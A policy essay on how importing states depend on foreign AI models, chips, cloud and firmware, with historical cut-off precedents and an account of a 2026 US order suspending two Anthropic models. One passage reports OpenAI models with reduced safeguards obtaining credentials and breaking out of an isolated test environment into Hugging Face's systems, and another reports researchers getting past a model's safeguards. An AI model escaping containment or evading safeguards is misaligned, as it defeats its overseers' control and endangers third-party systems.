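# Remote disablement and dependency risk for states that run imported AI models and chips

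## What a state depends on when it imports AI

Most states that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get it from abroad. According to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that develops and runs the most capable systems, and all fifty top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. Nearly every other state is an importing state, meaning one whose government, armed forces or economy runs AI supplied from abroad. The supplier state is the one whose law binds the company supplying the AI. Remote disablement means stopping or degrading a product or service from a distance after the customer has begun to use it. *Locked in* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, calls it "a realistic possibility" that the United Kingdom's critical systems get cut off. How much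 a state would lose, and how fast, depends on what it has imported.

A finance ministry might use three AI systems. Its staff draft and translate with a hosted model, which they access over a network and which runs on the supplier's computers. Its fraud investigators run their own software on machines rented from a foreign cloud company, in a data centre a few miles away. The ministry also runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on several racks of imported accelerators in its basement. Accelerators are the chips that do the calculations for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known.

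The drafting assistant depends on its foreign supplier for every request, because the supplier's machines process each one. The fraud software needs the cloud company to keep the ministry's account open and its login system working. The servers in the basement need electricity and cooling, which are supplied domestically, and on an ordinary day they may need nothing from abroad. Eventually, though, they will need something from a foreign supplier, such as a fix for a security flaw, a driver for a newer model, or a replacement for a failed board.

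### The layers

At the hardware level, a ministry depends on its supplier for new chips. Accelerators it has already bought and installed keep working even if the manufacturer stops selling to it. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI GPUs at around 80 per cent and considers the small makers in third countries risky choices for national infrastructure. Nvidia in turn relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply.

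Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, and drivers are the programs that let the rest of the computer send it work. Makers usually sign each version of their firmware with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key before running the firmware. This blocks firmware from anyone but the maker, including the chip's owner. If the maker stops issuing fixes, the installed version keeps working, but a ministry that owns the chips cannot load its own fixes, however skilled its engineers are.

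Cloud customers rent machines over which the provider keeps administrator powers. Amazon had 32 per cent of the world market in 2024, Microsoft 23 and Google 10, by Dale's figures. Few countries have AI-capable cloud capacity on their soil. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, examined nine leading providers that cover roughly 70 per cent of the market. It found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

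A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A user with only a login can use the model for as long as the supplier allows. Running it independently requires the file of weights and enough suitable hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than any single accelerator holds in memory, so a ministry that has downloaded the file still needs racks of foreign chips to use it.

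Updates are a separate layer of dependence because installing them and skipping them both carry risks. A ministry that never installs them accumulates known security holes, but installing every one gives the supplier, and anyone who has broken into the supplier, a regular way into the ministry's machines. A ministry that uses a hosted model doesn't get this choice, because the supplier changes the model on its side.

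Finally, a state needs spare boards, the maker's diagnostic tools and engineers trained to work on the hardware so that it can repair and replace its chips. How long the chips stay useful depends on these, though national AI strategies tend to overlook them.

*The AI supply chain*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements by the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. These layers describe how companies build AI, but they are poorly suited to judging the effects of a cut-off. A finished model no longer needs its training data, and the list has no separate layer for updates and spare parts.

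If every foreign link failed on the same morning, the drafting assistant would stop at once. So would the fraud software, although the ministry owns the code and could move it if it had kept a copy of its data and had somewhere else to run it. The hardware in the basement would keep running, but it would get worse over the following months as flaws went unpatched, newer models needed newer drivers, and boards failed one by one. The number of spares the ministry should buy in advance depends on how quickly the boards fail.

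An AI system housed in a ministry's own building may still depend on outside services. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns of governments that think their system is sovereign when some of its essential operations require the vendor's keys, proprietary software for managing the machines, or a cloud region in another country. If the program that schedules the ministry's jobs must check a licence with a server abroad, a failed check will leave working chips idle. A system stops working when any layer it needs does, so systems with many such layers are more vulnerable.

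### Five acts and three actors

"Kill switch" is the popular phrase for all of this, and it runs together acts that have very different effects.

A supplier can end a service by closing an account or withdrawing a model. This takes effect immediately, but only on things the supplier still operates. Refusing new sales does not affect what is already installed, so it is not remote disablement, though over enough years it can do as much damage. The American controls of October 2022, for example, restricted Chinese buyers' future purchases of advanced chips. Refusing updates or repairs falls between the two, because the product works at first but becomes less safe and useful over time.

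A supplier can also leave a product running but openly limit it, by capping its speed, blocking certain subjects or withholding a feature from certain countries. The United States did something similar with GPS, deliberately degrading the civilian signal until 2000. Because the limit is open, the customer can plan around it.

Covert alteration is the hardest form of interference for an importing state to detect. A hosted model could give slightly worse answers to one government's users, or an update could carry code that stays inactive until it receives a signal. The state would get no notice and could not easily tell when the harm began. Its fraud investigators, for example, might rely on bad output for months before anybody compared it with another source. Covert alteration is also the hardest to assess soberly, because the state could find no evidence of it whether the supplier was honest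 or a competent saboteur had altered the system. Officials have to ask how such a change could reach the system and whether any test would reveal it.

The parties likely to disable or withdraw imported AI are the supplier, the supplier state and an intruder who takes over the supplier's channel, and their motives and powers differ. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that companies can allocate scarce capacity, set licence terms, change interfaces or decline to serve particular customers and countries, while governments can restrict exports of processors, equipment, design tools and cloud services. A supplier may also act for non-political reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers borrow far more than they earn, and some could cease trading or change hands. A contract with a long notice period offers real protection against a purely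 commercial withdrawal.

A supplier's promises to its customers offer weak protection against the supplier's own government, because the company must obey that government whatever it has promised. If the government orders it to disable a customer's system, the company still carries out the shutdown but no longer has the power to reverse it.

An intruder needs no legal authority, only the supplier's technical access, such as an administrator's password, control of the server that distributes updates, or the key that signs firmware. With that access, an intruder can end, limit or alter almost anything the supplier could, but cannot impose a lasting refusal to sell chips, which takes a company or a government. Because the supplier will try to restore service, a break-in at a hosted model may disrupt it for days, while a hostile government order may last for years. A stolen signing key is worse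 because chips already in use will accept any firmware the thief signs with it.

A state that downloads its models from a public repository depends on the repository's security as well as on the developer's good faith. Hugging Face, the largest such repository, held over 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

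### How a government reaches a product abroad

A state has jurisdiction over a company when its courts and agencies can give the company orders and punish it for disobeying. A headquarters on its territory is usually enough, and the orders can cover what the company does elsewhere. Several countries, including the United States and China, can require their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. A foreign-owned data centre is therefore subject to both local law and the law of its owner's home country. The Oxford and Aalto researchers assess "compute sovereignty" at three levels: how much AI computing capacity is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. A country can have plenty of capacity on its territory and still depend on foreign companies for both the data centres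 and the accelerators.

Export control is the legal tool that matters most here. It requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. American controls on AI began with chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 a new rule extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the controls reached a running service when the US developer Anthropic had to disable two models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

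Export controls affect daily use more directly when they cover hosted models than when they cover chips or weights. Refusing a licence for the next shipment does not stop chips that have already been exported, and downloaded weights also stay where they are. A hosted model has to be delivered with every request, so a new licence requirement can interrupt it at any time. Notice can range from a published rule that gives months to comply to an is-informed letter, in which the US Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. The foreign customer need not receive a copy of the letter.

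### Home state and place of production

The discussion so far has placed the supplier in one country, but most of the AI supply chain is harder to assign to a single country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which are distinct inputs or services such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. It records two types of position for 47 countries and territories. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies it, even if the firm's factories are abroad. It has a territorial position if the element is mined, processed, manufactured or delivered inside the country, whoever owns the operation.

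Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions in the chain and one territorial position, while Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms. If the Swiss government wanted to interrupt supply, it could give orders to important companies at nine points in the chain but could close little on its own soil. Vietnam could hold finished goods at the port. It could not so easily command the foreign parent companies, which keep the designs and the customers and may have plants in other countries. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of connection by itself establishes government control.

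A supplier can be caught between two governments. Late in 2025 the Dutch government moved to take control of the European operations of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded with export controls on the company's chips, which disrupted the car industry, according to RUSI's commentary. The chips were ordinary components, not AI accelerators, but a buyer who had checked only where Nexperia was headquartered would have missed that China could stop the shipments.

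The difference between jurisdiction over the factory and jurisdiction over the firm's headquarters is even greater for remote disablement. A government with only the factory can stop new chips and spare parts, while one with the headquarters can also order the firm to end a service, withhold firmware or use its signing key. Taiwan could interrupt the finance ministry's next order of accelerators, but a government would need power over Nvidia, an American company, to reach the accelerators already in the ministry's basement through their firmware.

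The Cambridge counts show where countries take part in the chain but don't measure how much power they have. Several firms supplying the same element count as one position, and nine easily replaced positions may give less leverage than one that nobody else can fill. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that matter, including the cost of switching, the time needed to qualify a substitute, the stocks on hand, and the time needed to build new capacity. Even when a substitute chip exists, the buyer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

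National strategies are a poor guide to what a state depends on when it imports AI. In the 117 policy documents analysed in the Cambridge study, about a third of all references to elements concern four of the 137: public subsidy and investment, standards bodies, the rules on where data is hosted, and specialised or national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned. An official who used such documents to list a state's dependencies would probably include the data centre but omit the networking equipment inside it.

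The times in the table are rough estimates from how each layer works. Stocks, contracts and a tested fallback can lengthen them.

| Layer | Act | Actor | Likely notice | Time until function is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Ending the service | Supplier | Weeks or months, if the contract requires it | At once on the closing date |
| Hosted model | Ending the service | Supplier state, through the supplier | Possibly none | Minutes to days |
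| Hosted model | Openly limiting it | Supplier or supplier state | A change of terms, sometimes on the day | At once, for the tasks affected |
| Hosted model | Covertly altering it | Supplier, supplier state or intruder | None | At once, but perhaps unnoticed for months |
| Cloud | Ending the service | Supplier, supplier state or intruder | From the contract period down to none | Minutes to days |
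| Chip | Refusing new sales | Supplier, supplier state or state of production | A published rule, a refused licence or a late delivery | None for installed chips; a growing shortage over years |
| Firmware and drivers | Refusing updates | Supplier or supplier state | An announcement, or silence | Months to years; security suffers first |
| Firmware and drivers | Covertly altering them | Supplier, supplier state or intruder | None | From installation, or whenever the attacker chooses |
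| Downloaded open-weight model | Refusing new versions | Developer or its home state | Usually public | None; the model falls behind newer ones |
| Repair and replacement | Refusing parts or service | Supplier, supplier state or state of production | A refused order | Months to years, as spares run out |

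## Judging the likelihood of a cut-off from past cases

Officials need to judge how likely a supplier or its government is to act against an importing state, as well as what either could do. AI has little history to learn from, but older technologies have more. Since 1979 governments have withheld aircraft parts, turbine components, bank messaging and phone chips from foreign customers. Two intelligence services also secretly owned a company that sold rigged cipher machines to much of the world. These cases show well what a cut-off is like, but they are a poor guide to how often one happens.

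### How dependence becomes influence

Economist Albert Hirschman's classic *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) argues that trade strengthens a state in two ways. It brings in goods the state needs for war, and it gives the state power over partners that would suffer if it stopped trading, which Hirschman called the "influence effect". In the economist Barry Eichengreen's summary, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself.

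The effect is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and when replacing it would be slower and more painful. In the 1930s Germany bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in southeastern Europe, each of which mattered little to Germany's own trade. Germany could benefit without halting its purchases, because ministers in the smaller countries could see the damage a stoppage would do, and exporters who depended on the German market had good reason to lobby for good relations.

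In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described a similar aim for AI chips. He wanted to sell China enough of them that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). Chinese officials told developers not to buy the chips, Nvidia's H20s, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. China could refuse because it has its own chipmakers, which most importing states do not.

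Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries, and Farrell and Newman (2019) extended his argument to networks in *Weaponised interdependence*. Much international business runs through a few hubs, such as a messaging service that nearly all banks use. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and each new user gives the next one more reason to join. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

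To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and states that share jurisdiction may have to act together. A state also needs suitable institutions at home, which can differ between the two effects. In 2019 the United States had laws that forced its internet companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off, and successive administrations saw an open internet as good for American business and influence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that this has changed, at least for AI.

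Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed much of the earlier theory of interdependence, expected such imbalances to shrink as rival hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that the big networks have become more centralised, but they accept that a market with many sellers and no central point, such as oil, is hard to use as a weapon. By that test, accelerators are a much better chokepoint than open-weight models, because no central supplier can cut off a model that users have already downloaded. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the condition so that any actor with the right position in a network can exploit it. That would include an AI company acting on its own.

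### Equipment: Iran's F-14s and the Siberian pipeline

Iran bought its F-14 fighters as one of Washington's closest military partners. President Nixon agreed to the sale after visiting Tehran in 1972, and Iran received 79 aircraft, ten years of spare parts and American training for its pilots, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). In 1979 a revolution overthrew the Shah. The American technicians had already left by the time students seized the US embassy that November and President Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

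Iran struggled to keep its F-14s flying even though nobody had switched them off. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that in September 1980, as war with Iraq approached, most of the 77 surviving aircraft could not fly or had no working radar, but that Iran had about a dozen back in service within days of the first clashes. Iran tried to keep about 60 operational, but managed only 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986.

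Accounts differ on the reason. Smithsonian magazine blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff, and rejects the common belief that Iran ran short of parts. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told Michigan Public that Iran used up its parts very quickly and stripped many aircraft for parts to keep 20 to 30 flying. Both explanations may be partly right, since a short-staffed workshop also wastes parts. The fighters' long-range Phoenix missiles went out of use in 1986 because Iran had run out of the batteries that powered them.

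Iran responded with front companies, smugglers and a programme to copy components. When the United States retired its own F-14s, it shredded them to keep parts from being smuggled to Iran. The embargo shrank Iran's fleet over more than four decades but never grounded it. Iran was still flying about 24 F-14s in 2019, according to a survey cited in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019), and the aviation analyst Tom Cooper puts the number at about 10 when Israel began striking them in 2026.

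This is the closest precedent for accelerators that a ministry owns and runs on its own premises, but it probably makes their prospects look too good, because even a workshop skilled enough to copy mechanical parts cannot copy the secret key used to sign a chip's firmware.

The pipeline embargo followed the Polish communist government's declaration of martial law on 13 December 1981. On 29 December the Reagan administration announced sanctions on the Soviet Union, which it held partly responsible. One of them stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European allies, whose firms were building much of the pipeline, got about five hours' warning, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019). The crucial item was a compressor rotor that General Electric had patented. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) lists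 French, West German, Italian and British suppliers that all relied on it.

The French firm Alsthom had a licence from General Electric and could make the rotors itself. The Congressional Research Service (1982) found that no other European company had the plant to do so. On 18 June 1982 President Reagan blocked this source by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences, even where they had already signed contracts. In his *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982), he said the aim was reconciliation in Poland.

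European companies at first began to comply, but their governments then ordered them to ignore the ban, and France threatened to requisition the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American firm, if it did not deliver. Washington barred the defiant companies from buying American oil and gas equipment, which hurt American exporters too, and members of Congress started drafting legislation to reverse the sanctions. Reagan lifted them on 13 November 1982, when there was little sign of easing in Poland (*Reagan Pipeline Sanctions*, 2017).

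The administration expected the embargo to delay the pipeline by up to two years, while a Brookings economist told a Senate hearing that the embargo alone was unlikely to cause a significant delay. In its *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA largely agreed with the economist. It judged production by Alsthom to be the most likely way around the embargo, and expected much difficulty only if the Soviet Union had to rely mainly on its own equipment. In the six months after the episode, European firms signed new Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion, while American exporters encountered European customers who feared another embargo.

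Thomas Reed, a former official in Reagan's White House, wrote in a memoir that in the same period the CIA let the Soviet Union steal doctored control software, which later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline. If true, this would be the clearest early case of covert disablement through imported software. But the account rests mainly on Reed's word, and independent evidence of the explosion is lacking. It can illustrate what an attacker might try, but it is too poorly supported to count as a past case.

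### Degraded on purpose: Crypto AG and GPS

In the best-documented case of covert alteration of an exported product, the product kept working. Daily Sabah (2020) reported that Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. According to the Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each secretly owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA became its sole owner in 1994. The two services had machines built so that they could easily break the codes. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed came from these machines.

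The customers got no notice. Journalists and some customers grew suspicious over the years, but the operation continued, partly because many governments had few good alternatives. Full proof came only in 2020, fifty years after the purchase, when the Washington Post and European broadcasters published material from a classified CIA history. Switzerland's neutrality had falsely reassured buyers, who judged the supplier by where it was based.

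In Farrell and Newman's terms, this was a panopticon, and its owners had a strong interest in keeping every machine running. A supplier that gains intelligence from a foreign ministry's use of a hosted model might likewise be slow to cut the ministry off, so reliable service is weak evidence that a product is safe.

By contrast, the United States openly degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 so that enemies would gain less from it, not as a punishment. No particular event triggered the policy, and it affected civilian users everywhere, including those in allied countries. Users worked around it, for example by broadcasting corrections from ground stations at known positions. Replacing GPS altogether took far longer, and the European Union needed well over a decade to build its own system, Galileo.

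Indian commentators often say that the United States denied GPS to India's forces during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, and give this as a reason India built its own navigation satellites. Public evidence for the claim is thin, and versions differ about what India asked for. If India asked for the more accurate military signal, the United States refused to supply something India had never had. Switching off the civilian signal over the battlefield would have been a cut-off, but other users in the region should have noticed it.

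### Services and components: SWIFT and Huawei

Banks founded SWIFT, the main network for sending payment instructions between them, partly to avoid depending on a competitor. In the early 1970s a large New York bank was promoting its own messaging system, and European banks and the bank's American rivals worried about relying on it. They opened SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative with its headquarters near Brussels. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, creating a much larger dependence than the one its founders had feared.

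An international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT secretly supplied records for years. Refusing was especially difficult because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

In March 2012, SWIFT cut Iran's main banks, including its central bank, off from the international payment system over the country's nuclear programme. An American pressure group had written to SWIFT demanding action at the end of January, about six weeks before the cut-off. In early February a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT itself, and in March a European Union regulation required it to disconnect the Iranian banks on a sanctions list. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran's negotiators made restoring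 the link a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

In 2018 the United States withdrew from that deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions again. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian banks, saying publicly that it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. This may be the most instructive case for an importing state, because the company carried out a cut-off that its home governments opposed rather than risk losing access to the United States.

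Russia had more warning than Iran. In 2014, during the Ukraine crisis, Western politicians discussed excluding it from SWIFT, and President Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. Russia built one of its own. When it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU barred selected Russian banks from SWIFT in coordination with the United States and other allies. The Russian network helped keep payments moving at home but was a poor substitute abroad, where few banks had joined it.

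From 2019 the United States, citing national security, required American companies to obtain a licence before supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Google could no longer provide its apps and services for new Huawei phones, and later rules also covered chips made outside America with American tools. Phones that customers already owned kept working. Huawei drew on stockpiled chips and developed its own operating system, but it took several years to release a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Farrell and Newman trace a major rethink of the Chinese government's reliance on foreign chips to an earlier American decision, in 2018, to cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company.

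### Reading the cases together

No government in these cases set out to cut off a current ally, but allies were still harmed. The United States punished European firms in 1982, overrode European objections over SWIFT in 2018, and degraded GPS for allies and adversaries alike. Crypto AG's customers also included friendly governments, as the Washington Post's headline for *The intelligence coup of the century* shows. Germany rejected later US sanctions over another Russian gas pipeline as interference in its domestic affairs, much as it had in the 1980s, according to E&E News' *It's déjà vu for U.S., Germany in struggle over pipeline*.

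An alliance may also end before the equipment wears out. The Iranian revolution came only seven years after Nixon's visit to Tehran, and the F-14s lasted more than four decades longer than the alliance. Accelerators have much shorter lives, but the software and working habits that a ministry builds around a supplier can last a long time.

Open denial was much more common than covert disablement. None of the documented cases here involves a supplier remotely shutting down equipment that a foreign customer owned. The closest is an Iranian officer's claim, in Smithsonian magazine, that departing American technicians sabotaged 16 Phoenix missiles, which Iran later repaired with parts stolen from the US Navy. Suppliers had good reason to act openly, because a government that wants concessions has to let the target know who is causing the harm and what would end it. Covert disablement is better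 suited to war, when surprise is worth more than bargaining, so its absence from these mostly peacetime cases is weak evidence of what would happen in one.

Formal notice ranged from hours to weeks, but most of the targets had months or years of political warning. Iran's relations with Washington were deteriorating long before the embargo, and the first threats against Russia came eight years before the cut-off. Worsening political relations are therefore a more useful warning sign than the notice period in a contract.

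How long substitution took depended mainly on whether a producer outside the supplier state's control could already make the product. The Soviet Union could turn to Alsthom within months because a French factory had the designs and the French government was prepared to defy Washington. SWIFT gave way to Washington although its headquarters were in Europe. A second supplier in a friendly country offers little protection if it will obey the same order as the first. Where no independent producer existed, as with Huawei's chips or satellite navigation, targets needed years to replace what they had lost.

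Past cut-offs have a poor record of winning concessions. The strongest example of success is Iran's 2012 exclusion from SWIFT. Iran did accept limits on its nuclear programme, but the exclusion was one of many sanctions and nobody can isolate its effect. The pipeline sanctions won no visible concessions in Poland, and the measures against Huawei pushed China towards making its own chips. This record should give an importing state little reassurance, because a government that wants to punish or weaken a rival may cut off supply even when it expects no concession. Nephew, a former US sanctions official, observes that the Reagan administration described its sanctions mainly as punishment.

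### The cases that left no record

These conclusions all come from cases that became public. Hirschman's theory predicts that the most effective dependence will produce no such case, because the weaker state gives way before the supplier cuts anything off. Historians have no embargo to study if a minister drops a policy after a private phone call, or if a supplier state spends thirty years able to cut off a customer but never wants to. Covert alteration may leave no trace either. The rigging of Crypto AG's machines might still be only a rumour if the CIA's history of the operation had not leaked.

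These gaps distort the record in different directions. The list omits threats that worked, so it understates how often states lose something because of their dependence. It also omits the years when a state had leverage and didn't use it, which makes cut-offs look more common than they are. All the cases involve American power, so Chinese practice is harder to judge from them. China has used export controls too, on Nexperia's chips in 2025 and on rare earths in October of that year.

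The estimated risk of a cut-off depends heavily on how many uneventful years are counted. The cases above include six open cut-offs in the 44 years from 1979 to 2022: the F-14 parts, the pipeline equipment, SWIFT three times, and Huawei. To calculate a yearly rate, an analyst needs to know how many comparable dependences existed, and there is no agreed count. If there were 10 in a typical year, the rate for each would be 6 ÷ (10 × 44), or about 1.4 per cent a year. If there were 100, it would be about 0.14 per cent. Over five years, the chance of a cut-off would be roughly 6.6 per cent in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second, and this tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed number of dependences.

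Even a good average would mislead, because the risk varied so much between states. A state on friendly terms with its supplier's government probably faces a below-average risk, and one heading for a war or a nuclear dispute faces a much higher one. It is more useful to ask whether the supplier state has jurisdiction over the product, whether it has a law that would let it cut the product off if relations broke down, and whether it has used that law before.

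An official who needs a number anyway can give a range and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose losing an AI service would cost a ministry €50 million. At the two rates above, the expected loss over five years is about €340,000 or €3.3 million. Under either rate, a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying for €200,000 but not for €5 million. At €1 million, it would be worth buying only under the higher rate, so the official would have to decide based on their reading of relations with the supplier state.

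## Assessing models hosted abroad

The owner of an aircraft or a phone still has it if the supplier turns hostile, but the user of a hosted model keeps only the answers it has already received. To get a translation, a ministry's drafting assistant sends the supplier the text, the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the ministry's account. The supplier's computers check that the account is open, that the request comes from a country the supplier serves and that the model is still on offer, then run the model and return the answer. The supplier can refuse the request at any of these checks, or accept it and run something different from what the ministry was using the day before.

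### Suppliers' own restrictions

A supplier can close an account by cancelling its key, and every program that relies on the key then fails at its next request. Blocking a whole country takes more work, because the supplier has to use network addresses, payment details and phone numbers to infer where its customers are. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block their use of its API, which outside software uses to reach its models. China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there had been using the API anyway, and they had about two weeks to find a substitute.

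An AI supplier can refuse customers because of who owns them, wherever they operate. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not support, such as China. Under that rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore loses access while locally owned companies there keep theirs. If a Chinese investor bought most of an importing state's national port operator, the operator could lose its AI supplier even if no government intended it or took any action.

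Suppliers also routinely retire old versions. They usually announce a date, after which requests that name the old version either fail or go to its successor. New versions arrive quickly; Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A ministry that takes six months to approve a model for official use may finish after a newer one is already on sale.

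Commercial terms can change faster still. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported at launch that subscribers would have Fable 5 in their plans for only two weeks and would then have to buy usage credits. In July Anthropic decided to keep it in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original plan to a shortage of computing capacity and the reversal to competition from other models. Such competition protects customers against a supplier's commercial decisions but does little against a government order.

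A supplier can also change a model without telling anyone or changing the product's name. It can adjust the weights, rewrite the standing instructions it adds before each request, tighten the filters that block some requests, or send easy questions to a cheaper model. Most such changes are probably meant to save money or improve the product, but they can still do harm, for example if a translation tool starts to soften threats in diplomatic cables.

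### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse of that skill. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

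At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic understood it to include its own foreign employees.

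Americans lost access too, although Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut them off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. All its other models remained available, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8.

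The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including a rival's and an open-weight one from China, could find the same flaws. In his letter, Lutnick instead cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews.

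Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic describes those it reconnected as American. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

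Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July. Anthropic had announced the change, so the team at least knew about it.

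### A private letter with worldwide effect

The Commerce Department did not publish the order, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis from press reports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* judged that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department send companies is-informed letters, which it had often used to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese buyers.

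Just Security linked this power to weapons of mass destruction, but accounts of the letter itself point to a neighbouring rule on military intelligence. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that they understood him to have used section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is the members' letter. They asked him to confirm that he had used this section and give the factual basis for his finding. They also asked whether he had treated the models as an "emerging technology". If he had, the law required consultation between agencies and public notice, and they asked what authority allowed him to skip those steps.

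Earlier letters had typically named particular buyers, but this order covered all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. It was also the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an advisory from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that Lutnick stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover using it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, so it remains unsettled whether an answer from a machine in America counts as an export of the model.

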